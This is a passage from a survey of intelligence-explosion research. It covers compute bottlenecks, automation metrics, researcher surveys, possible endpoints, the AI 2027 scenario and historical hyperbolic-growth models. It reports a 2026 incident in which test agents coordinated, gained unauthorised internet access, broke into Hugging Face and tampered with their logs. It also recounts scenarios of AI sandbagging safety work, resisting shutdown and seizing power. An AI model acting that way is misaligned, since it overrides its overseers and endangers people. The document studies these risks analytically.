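The most serious objection to the estimates above, which Ho and Whitfill raise themselves, is that AI research needs computing power as well as researchers, because researchers test their ideas by training models. In 2024 OpenAI spent about $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on computing for research. From this budget, Ho and Whitfill infer that computing accounts for roughly two-thirds of research effort and people for one-third. If that division holds, a 1 per cent increase in artificial researchers, with no extra computing for experiments, raises research effort by only a third of 1 per cent. The estimates of r must then be divided by three, which puts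 them all below 1. Even the estimate for language models drops from 1.89 to about 0.63.

The division by three assumes that researchers can partly make up for a shortage of experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far they can. Over the past decade, computing has become much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. Companies should have responded by using far more computing per employee if computing and researchers are good substitutes, but the ratio should have changed little if research needs them in fixed proportions. The data consisted of 27 observations, each for one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

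Whitfill and Wu measured the response by the elasticity of substitution, which is above 1 when more of one input can easily make up for less of the other. The first version of their model uses raw computing power and gives an elasticity of 2.58, so a shortage of computing need not stop an explosion. The other version uses the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. These experiments have become more expensive because the models have grown faster than chips have become cheaper. This version gives an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. In that case, an explosion could happen only if new ideas became easier to find as AI improved. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, since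 human researchers alone could then set off an explosion.

The study does not settle which version is right. Its figures for research computing are especially weak. Whitfill and Wu relied on one press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and applied this ratio to every company in every year. This weakens the second version most, because a fixed ratio implies that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed. The first version also has a problem, because allowing for the size of the largest models completely changed the result, which should not have happened if raw computing power were the right measure.

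More efficient software might ease the shortage by letting the same chips run more experiments, provided small experiments are enough. If researchers must test ideas at nearly full scale, it doesn't help, because the efficiency gain also makes the largest models more powerful and the experiments have to match them. Chan and colleagues therefore want to know how well small experiments predict results in large models. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and AI might learn to do it better. However, Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithmic progress has been faster for large models than for small ones, which suggests that many improvements help only as computing power grows.

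Even if a shortage of computing power eventually limits software progress, that progress could speed up greatly first. Published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* uses a formula in which computing and labour are imperfect substitutes. With unlimited artificial researchers and no more computing power than today, software progress becomes about 30 times as fast. Acceleration then stops, but a year of progress at the old pace would take about 12 days, easily enough to count as an intelligence explosion under Chan and colleagues' definition. The result depends on how easily labour is assumed to substitute for computing. When a version was posted on the forum LessWrong, a reader objected that the ratio of researchers to computing had changed enormously without either becoming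 a hard limit, which would mean an even larger maximum speed-up. The post's author found the objection compelling against the simple formula, but less so if the scarce input is large experiments.

Data could also run short. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that after 2028 the supply of text on the internet will grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress. Developers have partly avoided this shortage in mathematics and programming by having models attempt problems and learn from automatic checks of their answers. This method suits AI research fairly well, because an AI system can try a change to its training and measure the result, but it is less suited to biology, where many answers require slow and expensive laboratory work.

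### Tasks that resist automation

Tadepalli's condition for capability depends on how fast the human share of research is shrinking. He estimates this from the time horizon, a measure developed by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. Since 2023, the time horizon has doubled about every 131 days.

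Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every task up to a certain length and none beyond it. He then uses the spread of human working time across the tasks in METR's tests to estimate how much work each doubling of the time horizon automates. His central estimate is about 60 per cent of the remaining human work. If people still did half the research, one doubling would leave them with 20 per cent of it and another with 8 per cent. He attributes slightly less than half of the growth in time horizons to software. The rest came from more computing power and would stop if hardware were fixed. Even so, his measure of returns on this side is 3.45, far above the threshold of 1, although the range is 0.60 to 8.22.

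This evidence supports the case for an explosion only if a task's length is a good guide to how hard it is for AI, and recent results suggest it often isn't. According to Cunningham and colleagues, models generally beat people at optimisation problems even when the people have between 8 and 40 hours, but solve few complex debugging problems. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6, which OpenAI released in September 2026, still fails some research debugging tasks that experienced people complete in hours or days. An AI system might therefore handle very long tasks of one kind but still need people for shorter tasks of another.

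AI's uneven abilities could produce what Cunningham and colleagues call a "growth spurt". Suppose that training a model involves two processes, each using half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process comes to need almost no computing power, training as a whole becomes only about twice as efficient. Progress is rapid while AI works through the improvements it is good at finding, then stalls. For progress to continue, AI would have to learn to improve the other process too.

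AI shows signs of moving beyond easily checked work. Anthropic compared its models with human researchers at choosing the next step in AI research. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic's 2025 models did better half the time, while Claude Mythos Preview did better 64 per cent of the time in April 2026. But a model that chooses next steps well may still be unable to start a productive line of research, and an earlier study of four attempts at autonomous research found weaknesses in both judgement and execution. Chan and colleagues say researchers still lack data on which tasks will remain hard to automate and how much those tasks would slow everything else.

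### Steps that take time

A large training run can last three months or more. If every new generation of AI needed one, extra researchers could prepare each run better but could not complete more than about four a year. Ho and Whitfill object that Jones's equation has no such limit. It implies that enough researchers could make almost any amount of progress immediately, but "infinitely many Alec Radfords" would still have to wait for their experiments to finish.

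Developers could avoid the wait by improving an existing model after its main training, as they already do, or shorten it by making training faster. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that past improvements in algorithms have made both experiments and training runs more efficient, so both could keep getting shorter. But if a new method halves the computing power a model needs, companies can either train the same model in half the time or train a more powerful one in the same time. If they used every gain to build larger models, the wait would stay the same.

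Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence of how much these delays would matter. Ord's theorem implies that a minimum delay of three months would rule out an infinity, but not an explosion as Chan and colleagues define it.

### How strong is the loop today?

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the feedback loop could already keep accelerating AI progress with the present mix of people and machines, whereas most estimates of r are for a future in which AI does all the research. They multiply three effects: how much extra research effort improves software, how much better software improves AI capabilities, and how much more capable AI adds to research effort. If the product is greater than 1, the acceleration sustains itself.

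They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. They set the effect of research on software at 1, because software efficiency and research inputs both seem to have roughly tripled each year. They estimate the effect of software on capability from the historical relationship between the index and computing power, in which each doubling of computing power adds about 4.5 points. This corresponds to an elasticity of 6.5 in their equation. The product therefore exceeds 1 if each extra point on the index raises research productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 raised its research productivity by that much.

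The estimate of the actual gain per point is much rougher. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Anthropic released 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. By April 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point. At 15 per cent a point, the gain would have been more than ninefold.

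Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. METR's 2026 survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would give only 2 to 4 per cent a point. Research also speeds up less than the engineers do, because much of the process is running experiments and computing. On these numbers the loop falls well short of the threshold. But 9 per cent is an average over more than a year, and the most recent points may have contributed more than the early ones. A small improvement could help research much more in a model that runs experiments than in one that can barely write code.

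The 15 per cent threshold is uncertain too. Estimates of annual progress in software efficiency range from about 1.5-fold to tenfold, depending on the size of the models and how much of their development is included. Other things equal, tenfold progress would lower the threshold to about 7 per cent, which the 9 per cent estimate would exceed, while 2.5-fold progress would raise it to about 18 per cent. Research inputs may also be growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assume. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If inputs are growing faster, each unit of research effort has produced less progress, which would raise the threshold.

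The least supported estimate is the effect of greater capability on research effort, for which Cunningham and colleagues say they have "almost no evidence". A company could measure it by giving randomly chosen teams newer or older models and comparing their progress. Outsiders also need to know how companies divide their research budgets between staff, experiments and running AI systems, and how fast their software efficiency is improving. The calibration helps organise this evidence, but it is too uncertain to use as a warning.

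### What the companies measure

The companies' own figures show a large change in how people do AI research. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reports that AI's share of its approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026. The share of its research and development that AI did with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. OpenAI and Google say that AI is involved in almost all their technical work.

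None of these figures measures how fast AI is improving. Writing code is only part of a researcher's work, and the code that is easiest to hand over to AI may not be the code that was holding research back. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. This does not necessarily mean they made eight times as many discoveries, since AI can produce more code than a person would have written for the same purpose.

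The 26 per cent figure is more informative, because it covers research as well as programming. Tadepalli explains that Anthropic divided the work into 378 categories, weighted them by the staff time spent on each, and rated how far AI had automated them. If every task were essential and needed in fixed proportion, research could go about 35 per cent faster once AI took over 26 per cent of the work and people spent the time they saved on the rest. In Tadepalli's model, which allows some substitution between tasks, research could reach at most a little over twice the human-only rate, even with unlimited AI labour. AI also assists people with the other 74 per cent, so the true gain could be larger. But taking over a quarter of the work falls far short of making research several times faster. Anthropic has published only the totals, so outsiders can't check which tasks remain.

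Independent tests give reasons to discount AI users' reports of their own productivity. In early 2025 METR found that AI tools made experienced software developers less productive. Those tools are now far out of date, but the result shows why measured output is better evidence than users' impressions. Chan and colleagues also cite March 2026 research finding that many AI-written code changes pass a widely used benchmark but would not be good enough to merge into the software project, so code that passes an automatic test can still need plenty of human work.

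AI systems have produced better solutions than human experts to one problem in AI safety research. An automated system has also generated ideas, run experiments and written a paper that passed peer review at a conference workshop, where standards can be lower than for the main conference. These are real contributions to research, but they are selected successes. Data on how often such systems fail, and how much human work it takes to correct their failures, would be better evidence of the overall pace.

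### What AI researchers expect

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were at universities, and the rest came from other businesses and non-profits. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI first helps with programming, then takes on parts of research under human direction, and finally runs whole projects. They disagreed about what would follow and how soon, and the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the company researchers.

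The interviews are better evidence of why researchers disagree than of how many hold each view. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and most did not take part. They found many of the participants through papers on self-improving AI, workshops on related subjects, or personal recommendations, so people interested in the subject were more likely to be included. They also told participants that an intelligence explosion meant "exponential growth in AI capabilities" that eventually needed no human help, which is a weaker claim than the accelerating growth in most of the models here. Participants could also call something an urgent risk without thinking it likely.

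In a METR forecasting study from the same summer, Cunningham and colleagues report that experts gave a median 20 per cent chance that growth in effective computing power, which combines better hardware and better software, would triple by 2029. Superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, gave 8 per cent. Both groups made their forecasts before most of the automation that Anthropic reported in 2026. In May 2026 Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI system could build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028, but his forecast was about automation and didn't cover how much AI research would speed up.

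Better evidence may become harder for outsiders to get. Seventeen of Field and colleagues' 25 participants expected companies or governments to increasingly keep their best AI systems for programming and research to themselves. The most common reason they gave was that a company selling such a system would help its rivals improve theirs. Ten mentioned the shortage of computing power, since chips that serve customers can't run research at the same time. Another ten described a pressure to sell these systems, because AI companies need revenue and investors to pay for their research.

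## Where would an intelligence explosion leave people?

People who expect an intelligence explosion tend to ask what the most capable AI systems will be trying to do and who, if anyone, gives them orders. Economists usually predict who will gain from a new technology by asking who owns it and what other people will pay for it. But property protects people only while courts, police and armies can make the strongest party respect it. If one AI system, or a small group directing it, could overpower everyone else, it might still pay for land and electricity, but nobody could stop it from taking them, so the outcome would depend on the goals of that system or group.

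This reasoning assumes that one party gets too far ahead for anyone to restrain it, that its goals survive as each AI system designs the next, and that superior intelligence quickly brings power over the physical world. The main possible outcomes depend on these assumptions in different ways.

| Endpoint | Who must be ahead | Which goals must survive | What must happen in the physical world |
|---|---|---|---|
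| One supreme power | One system, state or coalition | Any | It can stop rivals from catching up |
| Loss of human control, or extinction | AI systems over people | Goals that nobody intended | AI can run industry without people, or persuade them to help |
| Concentrated human power | A small group over everyone else | Obedience to that group | AI replaces the soldiers and officials whom rulers depend on |
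| Directed transition | People willing to share the gains | The goals that developers intended | Laboratories and factories can use the new ideas quickly |

Chan and colleagues group the dangers into three kinds. An intelligence explosion could happen faster than society can adapt, weaken human control over AI, and remove the checks that stop any one group from becoming too powerful. It could also bring benefits such as medical cures years or decades sooner.

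### One power at the top

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control major matters such as taxation and territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a superintelligent machine, or a moral code that everyone helps to enforce. It could allow great variety beneath it, as a liberal state does.

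All singletons can solve global coordination problems, such as arms races. But nothing outside a bad singleton can correct it. When a single country adopts a ruinous economic system, rivals overtake it, some of its people leave, and the rest can see that others live better. A bad singleton would face none of these pressures, and with good enough surveillance it might last forever. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that a singleton would eventually form. His reasons included the long trend from hunter-gatherer bands to states and international institutions, so his forecast doesn't depend entirely on AI.

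AI could produce a singleton if one party gained a decisive lead and used it to keep others from catching up. Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that this is more likely if the final stages of AI progress are fast. The growth equation shows how accelerating progress can widen a lead. If two companies follow the path that Chan and colleagues calculated for fully automated research, and one is two months behind, the leader's software is about 30 per cent more efficient at the start. About 17 months later, when the leader's progress has become ten times as fast, its software is about six times as efficient as its rival's. With exponential growth, the advantage would have stayed at about 30 per cent.

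A sixfold advantage might not be decisive. A rival with six times as much hardware could run as many artificial researchers, and one that stole the software would close the gap immediately.

### AI with goals of its own

Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so a more capable system need not be kinder. He also argued that very different goals call for similar intermediate steps. Whatever its goal, a system will probably do better with more computing power and money, and it will achieve nothing more if people switch it off. A system whose only goal was to produce research results could therefore come into conflict with people without being hostile to them.

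Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would cause human extinction. Developers train AI systems by rewarding good behaviour, but they can't directly choose the goals behind it. A system with the wrong goals might behave well while people could still correct it. Developers would then discover their mistake only when the system was too powerful to stop.

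The pessimistic argument also depends on the wrong goals surviving many rounds of redesign. An AI system has a reason to preserve its goals, because a successor with different ones would not pursue them. But to pass them on, it would have to solve the problem its human developers had failed to solve, which is how to give a system the goals its designer intends. If it couldn't, it might prefer not to build a successor. Good's selfish machine had a similar reason to hold back. The same difficulty applies to good goals, so anyone who expects superintelligence to remain helpful also has to explain how its goals will survive.

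Chan and colleagues expect human oversight to weaken as people do less of the research, because they will have fewer chances to notice problems and may lose the expertise to fix them. Their example is an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing about 1,200 AI agents on cybersecurity tasks. The agents were supposed to work separately, but they coordinated through a makeshift message board and gained unauthorised access to the internet. They broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to tamper with the records of their actions. METR investigated and concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. The incident is good evidence that AI systems can pursue a goal by unauthorised means and try to hide it, but much weaker evidence that they would seek lasting power over people.

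### People in command

If developers do learn to make AI obedient, they would remove the danger of AI disobeying people but increase the danger from the people who control it. Chan and colleagues point out that the checks between states, companies and branches of government work only while no party is vastly better than the others at planning and carrying out its plans. Even a dictator needs soldiers and officials, who can refuse to cooperate. Once AI does their work, a ruler needs the consent of far fewer people. Between states, a modest lead in military research could become decisive, which would give rivals a reason to attack before that happened.

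The hopeful version also depends on AI being obedient and the right people leading its development. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei imagined millions of copies of an AI system more capable than Nobel Prize winners in most fields, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. He expected them to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. This could prevent or cure most diseases and perhaps double the human lifespan.

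Amodei rejected the idea that such systems would transform the world within days. Cells and animals take time to respond to an experiment, useful data may not exist, some problems are too complex to predict, and people and laws restrict what anyone can do. More intelligence speeds up progress only until one of these limits holds it back, although it can help overcome some of them, for example through better experiments. He therefore expected biology to speed up about tenfold, even though the artificial scientists would be far faster and more numerous than human ones.

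His political plan also relies on a lead. A coalition of democracies would get ahead in AI, partly by restricting its rivals' access to chips, and then share the benefits with countries that joined it. If the plan succeeded completely, the coalition would nearly be what Bostrom calls a singleton. Whether this amounted to a seizure of power would depend on how the coalition used its position and whether its citizens could still remove its leaders.

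### A worked scenario: *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), is the best-known attempt to work through an intelligence explosion month by month. Daniel Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI, and Scott Alexander is a blogger who rewrote the team's forecast as a story. The team drew on trends, expert comments and about 25 role-playing exercises. The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that uses each of its AI systems to help develop the next.

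| Date in the story | What OpenBrain's AI can do | Speed of algorithmic progress, compared with no AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Help human programmers | 1.5 times |
| January 2027 | Nearly match the best human research engineers | 3 times |
| March 2027 | Do all the coding | 4 times |
| June 2027 | Do most of the research, with some human guidance | 10 times |
| September 2027 | Outperform every human at AI research | 50 times |

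These figures already allow for serious bottlenecks. In March 2027, OpenBrain's AI workforce matches 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times their normal speed. Algorithms improve only four times faster than normal, because the research involves more than coding and experiments need computing power. Overall AI progress accelerates less than the table suggests, since about half of it comes from adding hardware, which grows at the normal rate. When algorithms improve ten times as fast, AI as a whole improves about five times as fast.

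In the AI 2027 scenario, China steals one of OpenBrain's systems in February 2027, which keeps OpenBrain from getting completely clear of its rivals. By September, China's leading company is two months behind. OpenBrain's newest system, Agent-4, has learned to succeed at difficult tasks, but its training rewarded honesty only where someone could check it. Its goals are to continue its research, gain influence and avoid being shut down, and it secretly plans to make its successor loyal to itself. The previous system, Agent-3, finds that Agent-4 does better on some safety research when random noise is added to its workings, which suggests that Agent-4 had been using part of its ability to do the work badly. The evidence is inconclusive, and a committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

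In one ending of *AI 2027*, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs Agent-5, whose single goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4. Officials come to depend on Agent-5's advice, and the military, fearing China, gives Agent-5 more control. The United States and China then suspend ordinary regulations in special economic zones and let AI direct factory construction there. By the end of 2028 these zones are producing a million robots a month. In 2029 the American and Chinese systems, neither of which shares human goals, agree to replace themselves with a joint successor called Consensus-1. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 kills nearly everyone with biological weapons because people are in the way of its expansion.

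In the other ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. The researchers cut communication between copies of Agent-4, question them separately and catch them telling contradictory lies. They replace Agent-4 with a system that reasons in readable English. At first the new system makes research only 20 times faster, compared with 70 times for Agent-4, and OpenBrain loses its lead. To help OpenBrain recover, the government gives it most of its American competitors' hardware, which raises its share of the world's AI computing power from 20 to 50 per cent. A superintelligence that obeys the committee arrives in April 2028. It makes a deal with its Chinese counterpart, which betrays its own government for a share of the resources in space. Poverty disappears, many diseases become curable, and a world government forms under American control.

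Each assumption supports a different part of this story. The committee is afraid to stop because OpenBrain's lead is small. However, the extinction ending doesn't require any company to have a decisive lead, because the rival AI systems cooperate against people. Agent-4's goals pass to Agent-5 and then to Consensus-1 only if goals survive redesign. The robot factories depend on intelligence producing physical power quickly. Without them, Consensus-1 would still need people to maintain its power supply, so it could not safely kill them.

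Markets operate throughout the story but have little effect on how it ends. In the extinction ending, early investors in the economic zones become trillionaires shortly before they die. In the other ending, even the richest people have less power than the few who control the AI.

Kokotajlo and his co-authors say their account of Agent-4's goals is speculative, and that the story would be more optimistic if the first systems to automate AI research still reasoned mostly in honest, readable English. They recommend neither ending. Rodriguez and Cox describe the team's preferred course, *AI 2040: Plan A*. In it, the United States and China agree to ban runaway intelligence explosions, and superintelligence arrives in 2040.

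### How events compare

In February 2026 Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland compared their predictions for 2025 with what had happened. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) found that measured progress was running at about 65 per cent of the pace in the story, although most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. OpenAI's annualised revenue had reached about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion they predicted. The best score on a standard programming benchmark had risen to 74.5 per cent by mid-2025, below the 85 per cent they predicted.

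Two of the errors affect the story more directly. AI was speeding up research less than they had predicted, mainly because they had overestimated how much it was already helping at the start of 2025. They had also put OpenBrain's rivals 3 to 9 months behind, but later judged that the leading American companies were within about two months of each other. In January their group had already published a second scenario, AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), in which two competitors are only a month behind OpenBrain.

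If progress continued at 65 per cent of the original pace, the advance from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, rather than taking a year. Allowing for slower growth in hardware and staff moved this period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Kokotajlo's own median forecast for fully automated coding was later still, at 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s.

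The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported a revised forecast of superintelligence in 2034. The change was smaller than it sounds, because when the original forecast appeared, the forecasters thought 2027 the most likely single year but their median dates were already later. In April 2026 AI Futures Project published another update, subtitled "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!", which suggests that its forecasts had moved earlier again.

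Being roughly right about 2025 gives only limited support to either ending. The predictions for 2025 and 2026 mostly extended existing trends in hardware, algorithms and benchmark scores. No trend shows whether an AI system will pass unwanted goals to its successor or how fast it could build a robot economy.

### How much can intelligence do?

Chan and colleagues give several reasons why the consequences might be milder. AI could become superhuman in mathematics or hacking long before it becomes superhuman in general, which would leave more time to respond. Even generally superhuman AI would have to wait for experiments, for new supply chains to produce specialised materials, and for regulators. AI could also speed up safety research. Rivals might obtain the same technology soon enough to preserve a balance of power, and in some fields better technology might favour defence over attack.

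Slow experiments and supply chains are only partly reassuring, because they delay protection as well as danger. In an example from Chan and colleagues, AI could help design both viruses and vaccines faster, but a virus copies itself and spreads, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to each recipient. This kind of harm can happen if dangerous capabilities spread before the defences are ready, even if no one has a decisive lead and no AI system has goals of its own.

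How much protection diffusion offers also depends on how fast progress is. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that openly available AI models are four months behind the best closed ones. On the accelerating path described earlier, once progress was ten times as fast, a four-month delay would leave followers with software about 18 times less efficient than the leader's.

The fullest case against a sudden transfer of power is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they don't deny that AI could transform society. They treat inventing AI methods, developing useful products and adopting those products as separate steps, each with its own delays. Adoption can move only as fast as people and organisations change how they work. Factories took about forty years to benefit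 fully from electricity because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work inside them. On this view, faster AI research would produce a growing stock of methods that people had not yet learned to use.

Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power, the ability to change one's environment. Modern people have much the same brains as their ancestors but are far more powerful, because they have better tools, knowledge and institutions. People will have AI tools too, so the right comparison for a future AI system is a group of people using other AI, rather than one unaided human. They doubt that chess, where machines far surpass people, is a good guide to tasks such as predicting political events, where much of the difficulty comes from the world's unpredictability. They expect organisations to give AI important responsibilities, such as running an army, only after it has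 proved reliable in less important work, where a system that badly misunderstood its instructions would already have failed.

That safeguard works well against incompetent AI, but the system in *AI 2027* is competent and deceptive. Agent-5 would pass every trial, so people would trust it with power. It would not need force until the very end of its takeover. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem that developers can learn to detect, as they do in the slower ending of *AI 2027*. The Hugging Face incident also weakens their argument, because those agents reached outside systems during a test, before anyone had judged them reliable enough to have access.

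*AI 2027* also answers the objection that adoption will be slow. An explosion could take place almost entirely inside one company, which can use AI for its own research without waiting for customers to change their habits. Military rivalry could also lead governments to remove the usual delays. But the scenario requires manufacturing to change at a speed that is hard to believe. The United States makes about a million cars a month, so *AI 2027* reasons that converting a tenth of the factories might yield 100,000 robots a month. In the slower ending, output is on course to reach ten times that within months. *AI 2027* accepts that this conversion is faster than any in history, but justifies it by supposing that superintelligent managers would direct every worker and supplier at once. This assumes that better management can overcome shortages of parts, machines and practical experience, which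 Narayanan and Kapoor dispute.

The two sides later found that they disagreed less than the titles of their work suggest. In a joint statement in late 2025, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, they agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until it could do roughly everything people can. They also agreed that such a system would not be normal if it arrived and was widely used in the near future. Much of their remaining disagreement is therefore about how soon such a system could arrive, and whether society would have years or only months to adjust as it approached.

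## Does the long record of growth point to a singularity?

A forecaster can predict a singularity without any theory of self-improving machines. Population, output and invention have grown faster and faster over thousands of years. If the pattern continues, the forecaster can fit a simple curve to the record and find the date when it shoots upwards. The most famous date predicted this way, 13 November 2026, has now passed.

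### Infinity on a Friday

In *Doomsday*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) argued that people are an exception to the usual rule that crowding slows population growth. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for limited food and space, so their numbers level off. People can communicate and form coalitions, and a larger coalition may be better at producing food and overcoming hazards. The three researchers therefore let the growth rate rise with population size. This is the equation dA/dt = kA^p again, where A is the number of people and p is above 1.

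They fitted the equation to 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958. The best fit had p at about 2.01, and put the number of people N in year t at

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Because the exponent 0.99 is close to 1, the population roughly doubles whenever the number of years remaining halves. The formula differed from the population estimates by only about 7 per cent on average. It reaches infinity at 2026.87, or 13 November 2026, which would have been von Foerster's 115th birthday. The margin of error was five and a half years either way. The exact day was therefore a joke, but the paper was also a serious attempt to persuade people to cut the birth rate by about half.

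The close fit is weaker evidence for the date than it looks. The form of equation von Foerster and his colleagues chose allows only values of p above 1, all of which lead to infinity, so the data could determine only the date at which the population would become infinite. They calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted this date to within 300 years from the evidence of his time, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. But these margins compare the formula's earlier predictions with its later one, not with an observed event. Extended backwards, the formula puts the first human 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. Von Foerster and his colleagues accepted that it stops making sense when people are too few to communicate.

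Even so, the forecast did better than those of most demographers for three decades. Some of them wrote to *Science*, which had published the paper, to call it "manifestly absurd". According to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026), world population fell behind the formula only from about 1993. As late as 1987, Umpleby published a note in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule".

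| Start of year | Formula: population | Actual population | Formula: growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion | 1.5 per cent a year |
| 1990 | 5.0 billion | 5.3 billion | 2.7 per cent a year |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.1 billion | 3.7 per cent a year |
| 2020 | 27 billion | 7.8 billion | 14 per cent a year |

The growth rate began to fall long before the total population fell behind the formula. *Global population growth peaked six decades ago* (Ortiz-Ospina, 2026) dates the peak to 1963, at over 2 per cent a year, and puts the rate below 1 per cent by 2020. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026) that von Foerster "got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right". The formula predicted growth of only about 1.6 per cent in 1963, so the population gained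 a lead over the prediction that took 30 years to disappear.

In Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht*, the demographer Dalkhat Ediev explains why population growth did not stay on the curve. Growth had accelerated mainly because fewer people died young, and once child mortality was low it could not fall much further. Staying on the curve after that would have required ever larger families. At the start of 2025 the formula requires growth of 53 per cent a year, or about two births annually for every woman of child-bearing age. Surveys find that people almost everywhere want about two children in total. The global fertility rate has more than halved since the 1960s, according to Our World in Data, and United Nations (2024) projects that the population will peak at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

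### More people, more ideas

Von Foerster and his colleagues gave only a loose reason for the acceleration. In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer supplied a mechanism that accounts for p being about 2. He assumed that each person has the same small chance of inventing something and that everyone can use the invention. Twice as many people therefore produce twice as many ideas, and the growth rate of technology A is proportional to the population N:

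growth rate of A = gN

where g is a constant for how inventive each person is. Kremer also assumed, following Thomas Malthus, that for most of history people turned better technology into more children rather than higher incomes. With a fixed amount of land, a 1 per cent rise in the number of workers raises output by only α per cent, where α is less than 1. Population then grows until income per person is back at subsistence. A 1 per cent improvement in technology supports 1/(1−α) per cent more people, or 3 per cent if α is two-thirds. Combining the two assumptions gives

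dN/dt = [g/(1−α)]N²

This is the p = 2 case, and it reaches infinity in finite time.

In Kremer's model, better farming lets the same land feed more researchers, just as in the recent models of AI research, better software lets the same hardware run more researchers. His simplest version, like Bostrom's model, assumes that ideas never get harder to find.

Kremer compared the model with population estimates going back a million years.

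| Period | Population | Average doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 BC to 10,000 BC | 125,000 to 4 million | 200,000 years |
| 10,000 BC to AD 1 | 4 million to 170 million | 1,850 years |
| AD 1 to 1900 | 170 million to 1.6 billion | 580 years |
| 1900 to 1960 | 1.6 billion to 3 billion | 67 years |
| 1960 to 1990 | 3 billion to 5.3 billion | 37 years |
| 1990 to 2024 (United Nations figure for 2024) | 5.3 billion to 8.2 billion | 55 years |

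The broad pattern fits until the last row, though it is less regular than these averages suggest. The population more than tripled in the thousand years before AD 1, then grew by only about half in the next thousand, although the model predicts that growth should have sped up. The oldest figures are also very uncertain. Nobody counted people a million years ago, so researchers multiplied the area of land they thought was inhabited by a guess at how many people it could support. Any regularity in their guesses therefore also appears in the curve.

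Kremer's better test doesn't depend on those guesses. When the ice sheets melted about 12,000 years ago, rising seas separated the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and small Flinders Island from the Old World and from one another. If more people produce more ideas, larger regions should have advanced faster. By 1500 the Old World did have the most advanced technology and the densest population, followed by the Americas and then Australia and Tasmania, while the people of Flinders Island had died out. But there are only five cases, and the regions also differed in climate and in the plants and animals available to farmers.

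The link from ideas back to people broke after the 1960s. More people still produced more ideas, but the ideas made families richer, and richer families had fewer children. A fuller version of Kremer's model allows for this by making population growth rise with income in poor societies and fall with it in rich ones. The loop then slows down by itself well before the infinity.

### Kurzweil's accelerating returns

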